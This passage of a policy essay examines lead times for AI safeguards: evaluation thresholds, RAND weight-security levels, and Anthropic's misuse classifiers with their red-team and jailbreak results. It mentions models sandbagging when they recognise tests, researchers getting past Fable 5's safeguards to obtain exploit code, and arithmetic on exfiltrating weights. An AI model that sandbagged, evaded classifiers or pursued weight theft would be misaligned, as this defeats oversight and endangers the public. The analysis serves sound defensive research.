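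### The grey zone

A developer is in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone" when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet convince a broad audience that the risk is high. He expects Anthropic to stay there for a long time. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for its warning to persuade governments.

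The zone is wide because the two claims need different evidence. A benchmark result can undermine the case for safety in an afternoon. The case for danger requires a trial like Active Site's, or an actual attack, to show that people can carry out a long and difficult project.

Even a striking trial might not settle the matter. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the trial's AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. They also put the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. When 65 of them learned the results, the median fell to 0.2 percent, and 30 did not change their estimate.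 For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, the median rose only to 0.7 percent. More than doubling the chance of a catastrophe is serious, but it may not be enough to move a government that had ignored a 0.3 percent risk.

Karnofsky sees the grey zone as a reason not to promise a unilateral pause, because a company that stopped on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. The grey zone is also a reason to add safeguards before danger is confirmed. If developers usually can't prove that a model is dangerous until long after they can no longer prove it is safe, waiting for that proof leaves the model unprotected in between. The two conclusions are compatible because a safeguard that a company can afford needs less evidence than a halt to its business.

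### When a positive finding would stop the company

A company's own staff judge whether its models have a dangerous capability, and finding that they do can harm the company. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next thresholds after ASL-3 implied protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought models might reach those thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to have that protection by then without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company. He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare the safeguards on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

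Karnofsky was defending a new policy that dropped the pause, so this account helps his case. But he also admits a weakness in his employer's past assessments, which gives the account some credibility. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and warn that it could have misled outsiders about the risk. The incentive does most harm when the evidence fits either answer, because an assessor can then lean towards the more convenient one without saying anything false.

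Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee a sound assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, issued under the new policy, concluded that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR, which had access to some non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and had significant problems with analytical rigour. The conclusion may still have been right, but outsiders could not rely on the published argument, and the company still had commercial reasons to prefer a reassuring answer.

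### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose to hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cautiously than it would with a customer.

The possibility that a model fails a test on purpose weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model can't pass a test that is beyond its ability unless it cheats, so a pass is still good evidence of ability. A failure may mean that the model can't do the task or that it deliberately failed. To tell these apart, testers have to disguise the test, compare results across related tasks, or train the model further to see whether hidden ability emerges. These methods take time, and if they miss the ability, the first sign of it may come from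 real use.

In its report, Anthropic considers evaluation awareness and sandbagging as possible flaws in its evidence. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough of deception to invalidate the results. Anthropic has to make that judgement again for each stronger model, and the judgement rests partly on tests that the model might also recognise as tests.

### Three standards of proof

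A rule can require confirmation that a model has crossed the threshold before safeguards apply, or it can apply them as soon as the developer cannot rule this out, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4. Google DeepMind's framework adds an early-warning alert, set to go off before a model reaches the threshold.

The planning trial shows how much this choice matters. Anthropic gave the Opus 4 score as 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points. Dividing that by the internet group's 25 percent gives an uplift of about 2.0 to 3.0, which includes the threshold of 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.1, clearly below the threshold. Anthropic weighs several kinds of evidence and doesn't apply a formula, but its two decisions match what this test alone would suggest under a "cannot be ruled out" standard.

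Suppose, then, that the margin of error is always 0.5 either way, and that a developer sets an alert at 1.5.

| Standard | Measured uplift that triggers it | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 3.3 or more | Very rare | Common, including most models just above the threshold |
| Cannot be ruled out | 2.3 or more | Common for models just below the threshold | Rare, if the test is sound |
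| Early-warning alert | 1.5 or more | Most common | Rarest, though a model can jump past the alert and the threshold at once |

If the margin is a 95 percent interval, a model exactly at the threshold would score 3.3 or more only about once in 40 tests, so a rule that requires confirmation would almost always miss it. A rule based on "cannot be ruled out" would miss it about once in 40 tests. But this second rule would also flag a model with a true uplift of 2.3, safely below the threshold, half the time. More participants would narrow the margin and reduce both kinds of error, but recruiting them takes time. Adding participants also can't correct for a test that measures the wrong skill or a model that performs below its ability.

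Under the first two standards, a false alarm forces the developer to either hold back the model or apply safeguards that may block legitimate research. An alert only has to start the work of preparing those safeguards, so a developer can tolerate more false alarms. In this example, the alert would have gone off for Sonnet 3.7, which had an uplift of 1.53, and given Anthropic about three months to prepare before the release of Opus 4. It would also have gone off for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged safe without ASL-3.

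In practice, Anthropic used two standards in 2025. It started preparing protections when it saw signs of progress in Sonnet 3.7, and applied them when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had dangerous capabilities. Righetti similarly recommends deciding separately when to start building safeguards and when they must work reliably.

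## How long it takes to secure model weights

Starting early matters most for weight security, because its slowest parts take years to build. The lead time depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. Commercial products and careful configuration will stop an amateur, but resisting a major power's intelligence service may require special buildings, chips and staff.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five levels by the attackers that each should stop. The researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons, and estimated which attackers could carry out each.

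| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that begin at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for any easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for working with the weights, an insider-threat programme |
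| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The best state attackers hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and any single layer might contain one.

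The same state can be an SL4 or SL5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the model. Security that was adequate can therefore become inadequate when the developer trains a model more worth stealing, even if hackers get no better.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Several of the measures it requires did not exist yet, some could take years, and completing the list would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. An estimate of how long it takes to reach SL5 therefore covers only the time needed to complete the listed measures, and nobody can be sure that those measures would be sufficient.

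RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before investing in the next. But it says a developer that must advance several levels within a few years should identify which measures at the higher levels take longest to implement and start on them in parallel.

### What makes each part of SL5 slow

The SL5 Standard, still at version 0.1, is largely a list of those slow measures. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They assume the attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

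| Part | Kind of work | Who else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded facilities | Construction | Specialist builders; a government, if the developer's own certification proves inadequate |
| Secure accelerator chips | Procurement | Chip companies |
| Vetted staff | Hiring | Possibly a government, for information that private employers can't obtain |
| Supply-chain checks | Procurement and testing | Suppliers and their subcontractors |
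| Isolated networks | Software, procurement and some construction | Makers of encryption equipment |

The facilities follow Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Shielding contains the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could use to reconstruct data. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need an additional 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Most of these features have to be in the building plans, because adding them to a finished data centre would mean rebuilding much of it.

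The draft lets a company's own security chief certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. If it doesn't, the developer will also have to wait for government inspectors.

Developers depend even more on outsiders for accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The draft calls for chips that protect the weights even from the computer that houses them. These chips would decrypt the weights internally, deny the host computer access to their memory, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. A chip company has to include these features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A developer that asks for them after tapeout has to wait for a later generation of chips.

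Existing chips offer part of this protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still relies on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and the protections that chip companies sell do not cover physical attacks. Developers can work around some gaps in software, for example by running only fixed bundles of operations that they have already checked for leaks. But Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

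A company can start vetting its staff sooner, because vetting needs no new technology. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Candidates fill in a background form modelled on the US government's. For the most sensitive jobs, candidates and their references also attend interviews. Only people cleared to the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The company therefore needs enough cleared people to cover every shift before it can open the building.

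A private employer can't see what an intelligence service knows about a candidate, so even thorough vetting may miss a foreign agent. Closing that gap could require classified contracts with the government or a new law. Ordinary government clearance is unlikely to solve the problem. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry and noted that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees.

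Supply-chain checks are mostly familiar procurement work. The developer keeps an inventory of suppliers, writes security terms that also bind the suppliers' subcontractors, and examines equipment for counterfeits and tampering, by X-ray if necessary. How fast this can be done depends on the suppliers' cooperation, and some parts may have no alternative supplier. The US government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

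Training data and code from outside also count as supplies, because an attacker can hide material in them that corrupts a model or gives it malicious instructions. The draft requires developers to keep all such data in a separate area until they have screened it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, no existing screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Meeting this part of the standard requires a research breakthrough, so nobody can predict when developers will be able to do it.

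The network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated areas that run only code the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't experiment there in interactive coding sessions. Much of the work is therefore in software, because engineers have to rebuild their tools around these restrictions.

The design also affects construction, because each enclave has to fit in one facility and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. Some developers are instead connecting separate sites. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places by dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure such links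 against a state. If not, a developer would have to find a new way to train across several sites or put enough computing power for its largest model in one place, and it has to choose before it buys the land.

### Preparing and activating

The Task Force aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to. The project's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months for activation. Preparation and activation therefore have very different lead times, and a developer that has already prepared when tests confirm a dangerous capability only has to wait for activation.

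Activation would presumably mean moving the weights and the people who work on them into finished facilities, cutting outside connections and enforcing the restrictions on code and access. These steps slow research, so a company has a reason to delay them. Preparation mostly costs money, and the company may end up paying for a secure facility that nobody needs.

No developer has shown that it can meet the six-month goal. Moving a whole research operation into an isolated network will probably expose problems that nobody foresaw. A developer could find some of them early by running a smaller model under the full restrictions.

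The target date may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast holds and SL5 is ready only in 2029, the models could arrive a year or more before the protection. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks SL5 will probably come after AI research reaches that stage on the default path.

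Nevo, the lead author on RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to shorten the preparation with a two-to-three-year sprint. The White House would coordinate it. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would assess existing sites, build small pilot facilities and then lead construction of full-scale ones. Other agencies would audit AI companies' software, fund more secure hardware and help screen staff. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, and the developers would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

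Nevo doubts companies will do this by themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone pays for protection. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, also attributed much of the problem to incentives. But a government programme would take time too, since agencies need budgets and legal authority before they can build anything.

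The pilot facilities could be useful well before the full-scale ones are ready. They would run finished models but couldn't pre-train new ones, and Nevo suggests keeping them as "emergency" sites for models found to need protection only after training. That would help in biology, where dangerous capabilities are often confirmed late. The developer could move such a model within weeks or months instead of waiting for a facility to be built, though it would also have to delete every copy left behind.

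### A faster step: limiting what can leave

Anthropic's ASL-3 security is an example of what a developer can do in less time. It is aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The more than 100 controls Anthropic describes are software and procedures, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved programs to run on company computers. Many of them copy the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

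Anthropic put the controls into force in May 2025, three months after it acknowledged, when releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next models might need them. The lead time was probably longer than three months, because the company had published its policy in September 2023 and could have started on some controls at any time after that. Even if the work took all 20 months, it was faster than the Task Force's schedule for SL5.

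One of the controls relies on the large size of model weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and watches for unusual traffic. Under this limit, a thief who copies the weights over the network needs at least t = 8S/r seconds, where S is the size of the weights in bytes, r is the permitted rate in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits.

RAND reported in 2024 that the largest models took up terabytes. For a model of 2 terabytes, the formula gives these times:

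| Permitted outbound rate | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At the lowest rate, the thief has to stay undetected for half a year. But legitimate users may hardly notice the limit, because text is small. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens per second, more than a large research team could read.

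A popular public service is harder to limit. If a million people use the model at once through a single site, and each receives 50 tokens per second, the site has to send out about 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in under three hours. This may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use. The case for rate limits is strongest for a model that only a company's own researchers use.

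A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number in the model less precisely. This might cut the file to a quarter of its size, which would reduce the 185 days to 46. The thief would have to run a program next to the weights to do this, and the SL5 draft's rule that only signed code may run there is meant to prevent it. A limit on network traffic also can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so physical security is needed too.

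In 2025, Anthropic described its limits on how fast data can leave its systems as preliminary. It expected to eventually lower them until a thief would have great difficulty stealing the weights before anyone noticed. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter limit, set in hardware and low enough to make the theft impractically slow even if nobody notices it. To set a low limit, a developer first has to know how much data legitimately leaves its systems, and Anthropic found that working this out also made it better at detecting attacks.

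### Where developers stand

AI companies do not publish their security levels. Thiergart estimated in her May 2025 talk that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Her estimate was a personal judgement and is now a year and a half old. Developers have probably improved since, but in late 2026 Anthropic decided to delay pre-training, partly to strengthen the security of its weights, which suggests that it did not consider its existing protection good enough for its next model.

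In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, notes that a company with fewer than 30 employees can reach the forefront of AI research. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean moving the whole team from all other work to security. Painter would like advanced security to become much cheaper for such companies.

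He also argues that if-then commitments already help with lead times, because managers hire security staff earlier once they see that missing security could delay their next model. If the capability still arrives before the security is ready, he expects the company to feel pressure to break its own limits, especially if a competitor has already done so.

Government standards are at an early stage. NIST and CAISI released Guo and Tomlinson's draft in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies threats that are new or more serious in AI. For example, a chip may still hold traces of one customer's data when the next customer uses it, and AI agents with access to internal systems can do the same damage as a disloyal employee. Its recommendations include closer monitoring of the gateways through which people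 reach a model, and logs that could reveal an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project, and these include most of the slowest parts of SL5. Companies don't have to follow the draft, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the US government has written earlier NIST publications into its contracts and could do so again. The draft is only groundwork for later guidelines, so a developer that waits for the final version before designing a secure building will lose time it may need.

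### Protecting the ideas behind a model

Outbound limits work because weights are large, so these limits can't protect the ideas that make a model good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these ideas, meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that steals the latest ideas can train a strong model of its own without stealing anyone's weights.

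An idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal an idea, and the experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At the two highest security levels, researchers could do sensitive work only in approved places and would face strict limits on travel. At the top level, nobody could belong to more than one secret project, and some staff might have to live on site.

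The top level also requires isolated buildings, which can take years to build and accredit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that might need the two highest levels to start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now. They accept that a company may reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas. If it does, a state that can't get the weights may go after the ideas instead.

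### Whether weight theft deserves priority

Security engineers are scarce, and protecting weights from the most capable states leaves them less time to defend against sabotage, leaked ideas and ordinary hackers. A sceptic can add that stolen weights soon lose their value. In cyber, open-weight models trail closed ones by only about half a year, so a patient rival could get much the same abilities for free.

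RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, they contain the results of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model, and a thief needs little else to use it. In 2024, running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Second, weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. A model's architecture, the structure it has before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many employees need to know it, whereas hardly anyone needs to copy the full weights.

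Thiergart took up the argument about rivals in her talk. She expects that if China draws level with the United States, each side will have more reason to sabotage the other's models, especially once AI does much of the research. A developer that lost weeks to sabotage at that point might never catch up. This is a good argument for SL5, but it also supports part of the objection, because it implies that theft is only one of several dangers.

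How much these aims compete depends on the measure. Vetted staff, tamper-resistant chips and a rule that only signed code may run protect against both sabotage and theft, and many basic controls are worth having whatever the threat. Limiting outbound data mainly helps prevent the theft of large files. The case for the most expensive steps to SL5 is weakest if a thief would gain only a six-month lead over open-weight models. It is much stronger if the stolen model can automate AI research, because the thief could use those six months to build a better one.

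## How long it takes to build misuse classifiers

A developer can build a misuse classifier with the engineers, buildings and chips it already has, so the lead time is much shorter than for the highest levels of weight security. Anthropic deployed its first strong classifiers 20 months after it published its safety policy, and it can now fix many weaknesses in them within days. The time needed also depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders make many of the same requests, so a classifier that stops attackers will also block some legitimate work.

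### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes its classifiers. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules that sort content into permitted and forbidden categories. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the model may explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but it may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier tends to block anything that resembles the forbidden subject.

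Next, the developer uses a language model without the usual refusal training to write a large number of example requests in every category, along with answers to them. Software then rephrases and translates these examples and adds known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Because models write the examples, the developer can change what the classifier blocks by editing the rules and generating a new set.

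The developer then trains language models on these examples to act as classifiers. One checks the user's request. Another checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, because customers expect to see the text as it is written. After each token, this second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

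A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that blocked as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations by at most half a percentage point.

Before launch, red-teamers attack the complete system, and engineers build it into every product that gives customers access to the model. After launch, the developer keeps looking for jailbreaks by checking past conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers and rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. It then uses the new attacks as training examples for the next version.

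### Testing the first classifiers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to pursue a weapons project. A jailbreak that works on only one question would not get them far, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got six answers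 at full detail.

Sharma and colleagues use that result in a simple model of a long project. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Real steps are not independent, and a partial answer may be enough for some, so the true chance could be much higher.

The prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers from a smaller model, this time to block help with chemical weapons. These classifiers stopped more than 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure is based on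 about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be nearly 50 percent larger. No human red-teamers had yet attacked this version.

Anthropic later invited the public to try to get past the classifiers on a system and make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Universal jailbreaks were therefore possible, but finding one took even a skilled person about a week of full-time work. The answers also tended to be less detailed than those of an unprotected model.

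### A cheaper successor

A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that takes far less compute to run. The original output classifier judged an answer without seeing the request, but some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to read both together. With this change, red-teamers found serious weaknesses half as often, but compute use rose by half.

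Screening conversations in two stages reduced the compute needed. A lightweight first stage checks every conversation and passes doubtful ones to a more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces internally as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second-stage classifier. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

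| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first generation of classifiers may have added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, which is what Sharma and colleagues found for a similar system. The latest generation adds less than 1 percent, so developers can afford to run classifiers on a model before anyone has established that it needs them.

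The evidence that the final version is also harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain much of the difference. None of them found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

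### From the 2023 policy to deployment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety policy |
| 2024 | Invited red-teamers attack the prototype |
| January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues publish their results |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 3.7, then decides to give its next top model stronger protections |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 launches with the new classifiers |

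Building the classifiers probably took less than the 20 months between the first and last dates. That period includes any time before the research began and work on approaches that Anthropic abandoned, such as instructing ordinary language models to act as filters, which the team tried before training specialised ones. The end date also depended on when Opus 4 was ready to launch, so the classifiers might have been usable sooner, or Anthropic might have wanted more time. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon in the capability threshold.

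Much of the first 16 months went into research. When Anthropic committed to this standard of protection, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and preventing that was a hard technical problem. A developer that starts now can use the published solution. It may still need many people, since the first paper alone has more than 40 authors.

In the four months between the paper and the launch, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in another bounty programme and finished building them into its products.

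### Work across the company

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky lists the work the classifiers required beyond research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and change them as the classifiers improved. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers had blocked and decided who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to get partner companies that offer its models on their own platforms to run the same classifiers and follow the same basic rules.

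Progress depended on people in many departments who had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. The officer who oversees Anthropic's responsible scaling policy met regularly with those departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thinks the policy was the main reason researchers prioritized classifiers, and that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. He is less sure that protection against this particular misuse deserved so much of the company's effort.

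An integration error can make a safeguard fail even when its classifier works. During the first red-team test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens before the answer stopped. A schedule that ends when the classifier passes its own tests leaves no time to find such errors in the finished product.

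Anthropic also vets customers who seek exemptions because they need answers that the classifiers block. It checks that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has kept to Anthropic's rules. Staff do this by hand, so the number of exemptions Anthropic can grant depends partly on staffing.

### Repairing a classifier

Repairing a classifier is much faster than building the first one because the training tools and the connections to products already exist. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. It expected to fix many weaknesses within 1 to 10 days. If an attack exposed a fundamental flaw, the company might need a new defence, which could take weeks to months.

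To test rapid retraining, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date. A language model wrote variations on the older attacks, and the company trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. False alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, so a quick repair can make the model less useful.

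With repairs this fast, Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. These gaps matter more if an attacker needs only a few good answers than if they need months of help, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker in the first case.

#### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users.

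Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model tested could write the demonstration. The company had an interest in showing that the problem was minor, but others can check these claims.

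The company rebuilt only a small part of its defences. It trained one improved classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company describes no change to the underlying model. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Mythos 5 began returning to some US organisations after the government gave its approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, a date confirmed by *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 19 days without Fable 5 are an upper limit on the time needed for the repair, because they include the weeks in which Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence. Anthropic does not say how long the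 classifier itself took.

#### Launching first and refining later

Making a classifier more precise can take longer than closing a known gap. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about everyday health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

In the weeks before the August update, the company rewrote the biology rules, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

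A developer can therefore shorten the lead time by accepting a crude classifier at first, but legitimate users bear most of the burden. Even after the update, Fable 5 did not handle requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic wrote that professional biologists could not yet use it for research.

### How well classifiers withstand attack

AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Still, it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, and biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend best.

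A more capable model is not necessarily harder to misuse. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort a developer put into its defences seemed to matter most.

GPT-5.5 shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix has worked. OpenAI released the model in 2026 with what the company called its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Lead time includes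 testing, so a fix that nobody outside the company could verify may not count as finished.

The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

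These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI published its results before Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier, so Fable 5's good result may partly reflect how much the classifier blocked at the time. FAR.AI had also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers earlier, which may have helped Anthropic prepare for such attacks.

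The comparison suggests that a first strong defence takes a long time to build. FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. It also argues that other developers can now use proven methods, because every weakness it found has a known defence. But published research shortens the work only for companies that decide to do it, and two of the four models were still easy to break 18 months after Anthropic published its method.

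### From biology to cyberattacks

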